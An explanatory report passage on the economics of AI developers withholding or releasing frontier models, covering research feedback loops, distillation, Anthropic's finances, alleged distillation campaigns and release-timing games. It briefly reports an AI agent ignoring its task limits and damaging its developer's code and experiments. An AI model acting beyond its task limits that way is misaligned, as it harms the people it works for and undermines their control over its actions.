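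A loop below the threshold still amplifies a gain in research effort. With 9% a point, the product of the three terms is about 0.59, so a small permanent increase in research effort leads to a second gain 0.59 times as large, then a third 0.59 times as large as the second, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times the original gain. This assumes the three terms stay constant, which they probably won't. The middle term, for which the paper has almost no direct evidence, seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out the loop passing the threshold soon.

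They also describe ways it could pass the threshold and then weaken. AI might improve only one part of the training process. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Or AI might get better mainly at optimising things a program can score, so benchmark progress would speed up without much improvement in the work customers pay for.

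### Teaching smaller models

A large model is expensive to run, so a developer may prefer to sell a smaller one distilled from it. The simplest method is to train the smaller model (the student) on text that the larger one (the teacher) has written. An owner can do something better, because it can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

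loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

Suppose a letter begins "The boiler has been", and the teacher gives "broken" a probability of 70%, "leaking" 20% and "off" 10%. A rival who has only the finished letter sees one of those words, while the owner can train the student on all three probabilities. If the student starts with 50%, 30% and 20%, the loss is about 0.89, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The owner therefore gets more information from each example than the rival does.

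Distillation contributes less to capability progress than to product progress, because the student is usually weaker than its teacher and the developer's best model is no better than before. If the student sells, it recovers some of the revenue the developer loses by withholding the teacher.

The best-known story about this remains unconfirmed. Press reports in late 2024 claimed that Anthropic had finished a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in January 2025 that training Sonnet had involved any larger model. Meta provided a clearer case in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick and said it had distilled the model partly from the much larger, unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth. But Behemoth was still in training at the time, so this shows only that a developer can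 use an unreleased model to train a product, not that Meta chose to withhold a finished one.

Developers also distil models that they release. DeepSeek published R1 together with several smaller models trained on its outputs. If a developer withholds the larger model, the main difference is that rivals can copy only the outputs of the smaller one.

### What withholding adds

A developer can use its model for research whether or not it releases the model. It gains only exclusive use of the model and the computing power that would have served customers by withholding it.

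The value of the extra computing power depends on what limits the speed of the research. If the earlier example project, in which AI triples the speed of 40% of the work, would take 12 months without AI, a developer that uses its model and also sells it finishes in 8.8 months. If withholding the model frees enough chips to run more agents, and that part of the work becomes four times as fast instead of three, the developer finishes in 8.4 months. Withholding therefore saves about 12 days on top of the more than three months already saved by using the model.

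The freed chips may do more good in experiments. Suppose that half of the unchanged 60% consists of waiting for experiments, and that the extra chips cut this waiting time by a fifth. The project then takes about 8.1 months, so withholding saves about three weeks. (These numbers are invented, and a developer that needs most of its chips for customers could save more.)

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that chips freed by restricting a model seldom stay idle. On 7 August, the company restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after finding early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. However, work on an older model may have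 been a poor replacement for the work staff had planned.

The same episode shows why a developer may get less research help from a withheld model than from one it releases. Developers often withhold a model because they think it is dangerous or unreliable, and those are also reasons to restrict it internally. An agent that ignores the limits of its task can damage the developer's own code and experiments. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this fault, and its own staff would have had to supervise the model closely. If such restrictions cut the share of work that the model speeds up in the example from 40% to 30%, the project takes 9.6 months, and more time is lost than the freed chips saved.

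Exclusivity stops competitors from using the model in their research, but doesn't make the developer's own research any faster. Exclusivity would matter more if the feedback loop passed the threshold, because a small lead could then grow. If the loop is as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a gain of a few per cent from withholding might eventually grow to several per cent.

### What AI researchers expect developers to do

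Many AI researchers expect developers to keep their best research models to themselves because of these advantages. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

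Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, and only four expected a public release. The other six thought that it would depend on the company or on government action, or that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the full model. One academic predicted that companies would distil their unreleased models into cheaper ones. According to the abstract, a larger number, 17 of the 25, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use.

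The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only about one in seven took part, and some joined because earlier participants had recommended them. An AI system, Claude, sorted the answers into categories. The interviews took place before most of the growth in internal use described above. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling models that they also used heavily for research. But some of their most capable models were available only to selected partners, so the majority's prediction may still prove right.

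The most common reason for expecting internal use, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10, and the danger that others would copy or misuse a released model came up in six. One former researcher at a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, in which case a company would earn more by using its chips than by renting them out. His argument works only until code review or experiments become the constraint, after which another $100,000 worth of AI agents may add very little.

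On the other side, interviewees in seven interviews said governments might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. In four, researchers argued that outside customers could get more value from a model than its developer could, since AI companies know little about most other fields. The most common reason for expecting release, also raised in 10 interviews, was money. A startup founder thought that people overestimate how likely secrecy is, because companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing revenue.

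## Revenue, computing power and the short selling life of a model

A developer that withholds a model loses income, but the loss delays its next model only if the money would have bought computing power in time to help train it. A company with a large cash reserve can go without a few months of extra sales, while one that spends its income as it comes in may have to cancel experiments.

### How sales pay for chips

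The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. A week later the company added third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) sets out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The other figures below come from The Indian Express (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

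| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.9 billion |
| The same, as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 58% |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |

In early 2025, Anthropic spent twice as much on computing power as its customers paid it, so investors covered the difference. By 2026, sales covered the whole computing bill and most other costs. Anthropic says its strategy is to reinvest revenue in research, staff and computing power, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). It also acknowledges it needs to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers.

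Investors are the other source of money, and Anthropic has spent little of what they put in. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, as thezvi points out. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that had more.

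The reserve makes it easier for Anthropic to sign contracts that it will have to pay for with revenue from future customers. By November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power. It owes much of this whether or not it uses the chips, including at least $110 billion to Amazon. Some investors are also suppliers, so if they are confident in Anthropic, they can supply it with chips fairly directly. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026), and Anthropic is a major customer of Amazon's cloud and chip businesses.

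### Ball's argument about the selling window

In June 2026, after the US government had restricted two of Anthropic's models, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball argued that delays do more damage than their length suggests. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball reasons that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and that its developer recovers a significant part of the cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore shortens the period in which the model earns most. Ball has an interest in the matter, since he announced that month that he was joining OpenAI, as The Free Press reported.

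His argument depends on when the profitable period ends. Suppose a new model earns an extra p dollars a month until rivals match it, and they will do so L months from now. If the developer waits d months before releasing it, then:

extra income = p × (L − d)

If L is six months, a three-month delay halves the extra income. But if something delays rivals too, such as an industry-wide order, L grows along with d, and the developer earns the same money three months later.

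Some of Anthropic's figures seem to support Ball. More than 80% of its revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article doesn't name the quarter, which could be April to June, the last with full accounts in the original prospectus, or July to September, for which the prospectus gave a few figures.

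Either way, the 80% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that customers move to new models quickly, not how much less they would have spent on the old ones. If Anthropic replaced every model after three months and all its customers switched on the first day, all of its revenue would come from models less than six months old, even if no customer would have left without the upgrades.

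The evidence from prices is also mixed. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July, and free-to-download models are only about four months behind the best paid-access models. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new versions reduced Anthropic's revenue by only about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion over the same period.

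Customers may also stay after the model has lost its lead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives a lead on benchmarks a half-life of six to 12 months, but argues that the difficulty of switching lasts longer. Companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and publish software, and replacing it would take work. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, so many of them can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end.

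Even if Ball is right about the window, a developer that fails to recover its training costs doesn't necessarily slow down. It spent that money before it decided whether to release the model. Its work on the next model depends on how much it can still spend, including its savings and whatever investors will give it.

### What a three-month delay would cost Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model and withholds it for three months while its older models stay on sale. Its loss is the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in, not the new model's whole revenue, because most of the customers would have gone on paying for an older one. The example uses these assumptions:

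- The older models go on earning $17.0 billion a quarter, as in the third quarter of 2026.
- The new model would have raised revenue by 30% from the first day.
- Anthropic pays for the same chips in either case.
- After three months, sales jump to the level they would have reached anyway.

The loss is then 0.30 × $17.0 billion, or $5.1 billion.

The 30% is a guess, but recent growth figures give it some support. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, though that includes new customers and heavier use as well as better models. OpenAI reportedly told investors that its growth sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI put its annualised revenue at $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year, a 40% rise. But it had also cut the prices of its cheaper models, and thought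 that this had increased usage.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The table compares the loss with that reserve.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Loss over three months | Share of the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.7 billion | 1.3% |
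| 30% | $5.1 billion | 3.9% |
| 60% | $10.2 billion | 7.7% |

The last assumption may be too optimistic, because customers who leave during the delay may not come back, and Anthropic's five largest alone accounted for about 21% of its third-quarter revenue, or roughly $700 million each on average. In a more pessimistic case, Anthropic stays a full quarter behind on its growth path. Its third-quarter revenue would then have stayed at the second quarter's $11.6 billion, a loss of $5.4 billion. If growth continued at 47%, it would lose about another $8 billion in revenue the next quarter. The two losses together equal about a tenth of the reserve.

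Anthropic has since become much richer. When it listed its shares in November, it sold 956 million of them at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and planned to sell another $26 billion worth privately. Together, these sales would raise about $105 billion before fees, bringing the September reserve to about $237 billion. A $5.1 billion loss is about 2% of that, so Anthropic could absorb it without cancelling any chip orders, and the lost sales alone would hardly delay its next model.

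Anthropic couldn't withhold one model after another so cheaply. It has commitments of $69.8 billion falling due within 12 months of the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That is about a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion in costs by the end of 2030, an average of some $105 billion a year. Its revenue has to grow a good deal to cover this, and some of the money would come from models it hasn't built yet.

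Some of the contracts are more flexible. According to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), Anthropic can cancel one deal for SpaceX's computing power from 2027 with 90 days' notice. A developer whose sales weakened could drop such contracts first, but it would also lose the computing power.

### The same delay at a developer with little cash

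A hypothetical developer a tenth of Anthropic's size earns $1.7 billion a quarter from its older models. It spends $2.2 billion a quarter, including $1 billion on computing power for research, and has $0.5 billion in the bank. A new model would raise its quarterly revenue by 30%, or about $0.5 billion, bringing the total just high enough to cover its costs.

If the smaller developer withholds the model for three months, it uses up its entire reserve. To keep the reserve, it would have to cut $0.5 billion of spending, and research computing may be the easiest large cost to cut. That would halve its research computing for the quarter, a loss of about six and a half weeks' worth. The delay costs both companies the same share of their revenue, but only Anthropic can pay for it out of savings without exhausting them.

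The smaller developer could borrow or sell shares instead, but investors would probably want better terms because it would have no new product to show them.

### What investors might conclude

For a developer that still needs to raise money, a fall in investors' confidence can cost more than the lost sales. In early October 2026, prospective buyers estimated Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances that month, and some estimates fell further when technology shares dropped in November. Anthropic then sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. If the $2 trillion estimate was on the same basis, selling the same shares at that valuation would have raised about a third more, an extra $35 billion. That is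 nearly seven times the $5.1 billion of lost sales in the example.

Withholding a model wouldn't necessarily cause such a fall. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed partly because users disliked several of the Opus models it had released, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Investors could expect future sales from a withheld model if they believed it worked and would go on sale soon. They would have less reason to do so if the developer had withheld it because of a fault, or if a government might never allow its release.

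Limited access can also cut off the investment behind new data centres. Ball's second argument is that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve about 100 government-approved companies. Investors need to expect that the market will be large by the time the data centre opens. A delay of a few months doesn't threaten that expectation, but a lasting rule against general release would.

### When the freed chips are worth more than the lost sales

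A developer that withholds a model can use the freed chips for research, which can make up for some of the lost income. Anthropic has too few chips to meet customer demand, according to its filing. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, and it expects to rent more.

How much computing power a developer could move into research depends on how it divides its chips now, which companies rarely disclose. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. If so, research and training took about 70% of the spending, but that was before most of the growth in sales.

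Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers now take a much larger share. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold while its computing costs grew less than fourfold. Suppose that serving customers costs 40 cents in computing power for every dollar of sales. Customers would then have used 20% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first period and 73% in the second. At 25 cents, their share would have risen from 12% to 45%. (Neither rate comes from Anthropic, and the true rate probably fell over the year as the software improved.)

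At 40 cents, Anthropic would spend about $6.8 billion of its $9.9 billion a quarter on serving existing customers during the three-month delay, leaving $3.1 billion for research. Serving the new model's extra sales would take another $2.0 billion, or about two-thirds of the research capacity, unless Anthropic rented more chips or turned some customers away. At 25 cents, serving those sales would take $1.3 billion of the $5.7 billion left for research. Withholding the model would therefore save between three and eight and a half weeks' worth of research computing. Anthropic's next model wouldn't arrive that much sooner, because research also depends on things other than chips.

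A simple rule shows when this gain is larger than the loss. Let v be the computing cost of serving each extra dollar of sales. Let s be the share of the extra revenue that the developer would have spent on research computing in time for the next model, and c the price of newly rented chips relative to the price of those it already has. For each dollar of sales it gives up, the developer keeps v dollars' worth of chips. If it had made the sale, it could have bought s/c dollars' worth. Withholding therefore leaves more computing power for research if

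v > s/c

For the small developer, v is 0.4, and new chips cost the same as old ones, so c is 1. It would have spent all the extra revenue on keeping its research going, so s is also 1, and withholding leaves it worse off. It has to cut $0.5 billion from research if it withholds the model, whereas serving the new customers after a release would take $0.2 billion worth of chips away from research. Withholding therefore costs it a net $0.3 billion of research computing, or about four weeks' worth.

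Suppose short-term chips cost Anthropic twice as much as chips under contract (c = 2). Release then gives it more research computing only if it would immediately spend over 80% of the extra revenue on research chips. With more than $130 billion in the bank, Anthropic already buys the chips it wants and can get, so s is probably close to zero over three months. Over several years s rises, because Anthropic will need revenue to pay for the chips it has ordered. Withholding a model briefly therefore probably speeds up research a little at a rich developer that is short of chips, but doing so for long eventually leaves the developer without enough money.

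This works only if the freed chips go to research. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them to whatever use is most productive, according to CNN Chile. Customers already want more than it can supply, so demand for the older models could take up the chips the new one would have used. Anthropic would then gain no research capacity, but it would lose less revenue because those chips would still bring in money. The new model may also need fewer chips per task than its predecessor, in which case withholding it would leave less capacity for research.

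Freed chips may also be unsuitable for a large pretraining run, which needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. A developer may serve customers from smaller clusters in many places. Those clusters are more useful for small experiments, running research agents and the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, which consist mostly of running a model.

### A developer with nothing to sell

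Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has gone furthest in operating without revenue. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. By November 2025, investors had given the company about $3 billion, largely because of its founders' reputations.

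That month Sutskever discussed the plan with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that SSI had more computing power for research than a comparison of budgets would suggest, because its larger rivals had set aside much of their money for serving customers and divided the rest among many products and projects. He also liked being free of the commercial race, which forces companies into difficult compromises.

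He saw two reasons to change course. Building superintelligence might take so long that SSI would find it hard to go on without a product. He also thought it valuable for people to see powerful AI in use, because reading about it doesn't have the same effect. Even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, he expected it to release the system gradually.

His argument about research budgets has weakened since then, at least as applied to Anthropic. On the assumptions above, Anthropic had $3.1 billion to $5.7 billion worth of computing power left for research in the third quarter of 2026, after serving its customers. That is at least as much in three months as SSI had raised in its first year and a half to cover all its expenses, including salaries. Anthropic uses a large part of its chips to serve customers, but those customers have also paid for far more chips than SSI could afford.

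SSI shows that a developer can raise billions of dollars without releasing anything. It is much harder to judge how fast a developer can progress that way, because by the time of the interview SSI had released no model for outsiders to test.

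## What rivals gain from a release

A developer's lead over its rivals can change while its own pace stays the same. Take a hypothetical developer whose best model gains 15 points a year on a capability index, whether or not the developer releases it. A rival also gains 15 points a year if it can study the model's outputs, but only 12 if it can't. Withholding the model then widens the developer's lead by three points a year without speeding up its own progress. But if losing revenue and user feedback slows the developer to 11 points a year, its lead shrinks by one point a year, even though the rival has slowed too.

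A company that mainly wants to stay ahead may therefore withhold a model it would have sold if it cared only about its own pace. How much withholding helps depends on what rivals could have learned from the model.

### What outputs teach a rival

Rivals learn from a released model mainly by distillation, which means training their own models on its replies. They see only the text, not the word probabilities available to the model's owner, but they can still use good replies as worked examples.

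Worked examples from a stronger model help most with tasks that the rival's own model almost never gets right, because a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning when every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts gets at least one success on about 15% of problems (1 − 0.99^16). If imitating the stronger model's solutions raises its success rate to 20%, that share rises to 97%, and the model can then keep improving through reinforcement learning.

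Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, with its own trial and error, to reason well in many kinds of environment. A rival that trains on another model's outputs still has to build those environments and pay for the reinforcement learning. Small models also can't learn everything from a larger model's outputs. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% and 62.1%, but a 1.5-billion-weight one scored only 28.9% and 33.8%.

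The most useful output to rivals is the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens tracking down a bug, then reports in 50 tokens that the fault lies in a date conversion. A student model trained on the whole text gets an example of how to rule out causes one by one, while one trained only on the report learns where this bug was and may learn to attribute other bugs to date conversions. Hiding the reasoning therefore reduces what rivals gain from each reply, while the customer still gets the answer.

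### The copying that Anthropic alleges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the developers had concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade work against written criteria.

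The MiniMax case is the most relevant to release decisions. Anthropic says it released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected to learn more from the newest model than from older ones. But Anthropic didn't measure how much the switch improved MiniMax's own model.

Outsiders can't check the technical records behind Anthropic's accusations, and the company has an interest in the matter. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. The article included no reply from the three companies. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier.

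In September a US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named the same three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. It described distillation as the core of their strategy and said that it made their development much faster and cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI. It also mentions a report that an American developer, Thinking Machines, had borrowed in the other direction by using outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

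EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these accusations don't settle how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The volumes vary greatly. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are few compared with the 5.3 million attempts R1-Zero made in its own training, although the US agencies say DeepSeek also drew on other American models.

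By October, Anthropic had found ways to sell Claude while revealing less of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new protections had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. The figure covers only reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so it doesn't show how many of Claude's ordinary replies rivals still collect. Anthropic also said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

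Even a cut of that size may leave rivals with enough to distil a model. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can distil R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, and a 99% cut 1 billion. The comparison is rough because the 100 billion probably included much besides reasoning.

Anthropic says the protections have also led it to turn away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that some legitimate customers have had to change their software, and that Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests since 24 September. The reported success is based on Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company doesn't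 know how long the protections will last. If they last, withholding a model will protect a lead less than it used to, because a developer will be able to sell its model and still deny rivals the most useful part of the output.

### Whether copying makes up for a shortage of chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI examines whether developers with so much less can keep up by inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods or training on other developers' outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more. A method that halves training costs for both would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

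Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers will invent faster than richer ones, since testing ideas takes chips and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Staff also move both ways between richer and poorer developers, taking what they know with them.

Copying methods is quicker than inventing them. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced reasoning models of their own within months, some with several times less computing power. But a rival that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months for a training run, during which the leader would keep improving its own models. Leaders can also copy other developers, especially those that publish their work.

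Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, helps developers with less computing power most. Epoch AI has only patchy evidence of how much it helps. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5's replies only about 56% of the time. The smaller model did noticeably worse on some benchmarks, however. From cases like these, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make computing power several times as effective, but probably not ten times. If it makes a rival's computing power three times as effective, a tenfold gap shrinks to an effective gap of about 3.3.

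Withholding a model would stop rivals from training on its outputs, but they could still hire people who worked on it. Rivals also learn that a result is possible as soon as the developer announces it, and can start looking for the method. A developer that publishes an unreleased model's test scores therefore gives rivals some of the information it is trying to protect.

### How far behind open-weight models are

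The lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models on its Capabilities Index since January. Its general estimate in October 2025 was about three months. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, has no general estimate newer than May's, but it has newer estimates of longer lags in two specific areas. These are six to seven months for cyber capabilities, from October, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, from September.

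The method probably understates the gap. It measures the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open model that scores at least as well or, starting from an open model, back to the earliest closed model that matches it. Because closed models improve in jumps, that closed model often scores somewhat higher than the open one and came out later than steady progress would have reached the open model's score. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives a similar example from June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index and matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

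Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks, and finds that the public ones may understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Outside services ran the open models for the private tests and may have run them badly, which could explain some of the difference.

These estimates also can't include models that nobody outside the developer has tested. If every closed developer withheld its new models for six months, open-weight models would seem to catch up, even if the unreleased models were further ahead than before.

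A rival can take customers from the best model without matching it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

### The case for keeping the best model

Rivals can use a released model to do AI research as well as to generate training data. Suppose a developer builds three generations of models, using each to help build the next, and pays for all the experiments. If it sells access to the third, a fast follower can use that model to build a fourth without having paid for the first three. The developer could forbid customers to do this, but the ban would be hard to enforce because code for a rival's training run looks much like other code. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, sell a weaker version or keep the best one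 to itself.

This argument explains how a follower could catch up cheaply, but not how it would overtake the leader. The leader has the same model, usually had it first, and can run it at cost while the follower pays full price. The follower also needs chips for its own experiments. Theft of the weights would remove the leader's price advantage, but withholding the model from customers doesn't prevent theft.

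A developer might also earn more by running its own businesses with a model than by selling access to it. The argument works best for financial trading. If only one firm notices that a share is underpriced, it might make $10 million. If five firms notice, their purchases push the price up sooner, and they might make $4 million between them, or $0.8 million each. A developer that sold the model to all five would collect only part of the $4 million. (These figures are invented.)

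Most work isn't like trading, however. A letter about a broken boiler is just as useful to a tenant if other tenants can write good letters too. Anthropic's customers pay it for work in many fields, and to replace that income with private businesses, the company would need staff, licences and customers of its own in many of them. Such businesses could more plausibly supplement its sales than replace them.

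Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026) makes a more moderate proposal. A developer with a long lead should sell access to its models at a high price, because customers have no good alternative. If several developers have equally good models, competition drives that price down, and they should sell products built on the models instead. A developer with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time, might do best to keep its newest model for its own products, because competitors with older models couldn't match them.

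A product built on the model can be a general release or close to withholding, depending on what it lets users do. A chatbot that lets any subscriber give the model any task is a general release, even if other companies can't build on the model. A tax program that uses the model only to fill in returns is much closer to withholding. It would give rivals less material to distil, while the developer would still earn money and see which returns users had to correct. Withholding the model completely would lose that revenue and feedback, but the developer would get them only for the tasks its products cover.

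The approach could also strengthen a developer's hold on its customers. Businesses value tools such as Cursor's code editor partly because these tools let them switch between different companies' models. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) notes that such tools can't offer a model their makers can't access, so some customers may move to the developer's own tools, such as Claude Code or Codex.

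### The case for selling it

Big Technology acknowledges that its proposal would probably destroy the income from selling access to models, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea that week, saying he wanted to put the company's technology "in everyone's hands".

Specialisation among both developers and customers weakens the case for secrecy. Developers have different strengths, so one whose model is unusually good at legal research, for example, can keep charging for it after rivals catch up on general benchmarks. Customers such as drug companies know which of their problems are worth solving, and will probably find uses for a model that the developer's product team would miss.

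Releasing a model also gives customers time to build their systems around it. In PitchBook's view, switching costs outlast a lead on benchmarks. If so, an early release can bring in revenue long after rivals have matched the model. If the developer waits, its customers may spend that time building around a competitor's model, and a better model later may not win them back.

Exclusivity can improve a developer's reputation for a while. After Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies in April 2026, the board of an Asian bank summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access. But customers can't confirm a developer's claims about a model they can't try, and their interest may fade if they never get access.

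Withholding a model has an uncertain effect on recruitment. Some researchers want people to use their work, while others may prefer a company without product deadlines. Sales help pay the high salaries that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, but Safe Superintelligence has hired researchers with investors' money alone. Withholding could also make a company's staff more valuable to rivals, because hiring them would be one of the few ways left to learn about the model.

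Finally, a rival may release a similar model first. The developer then loses the months in which its model would have earned the most, and other people get the capability anyway.

### A race to release first

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models this last risk as a preemption game, meaning a game in which each player wants to act just before the other. The preprint has not been through peer review, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete. Two firms start developing a model at the same time, and each chooses when to release. A firm that releases at time t earns

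profit = e^(−rt) × q(t) × market share

The first factor discounts later income at a rate r. The second is the model's quality, which in Qi's worked example is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The firm that releases first gets a share α > 1/2 of the market, and the other gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market equally.

With r = 0.1, a firm without a rival would wait until t = 2.40 (in arbitrary units), when its model reaches 91% of the maximum quality. With a rival and α = 70%, waiting that long is risky, because a firm that releases a moment earlier gets 70% of the market instead of 50%. Each firm has a reason to release before the other until the date is so early that going first is worth no more than going second. A firm that goes second and waits until t = 2.40 earns 0.215, and a firm that goes first earns the same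 amount at t = 0.38, when quality is 32%.

| Number of firms | Share for the first to release | Time of first release | Quality at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 2.40 | 91% |
| Two | 55% | 1.05 | 65% |
| Two | 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| Three | 70% | 0.17 | 16% |

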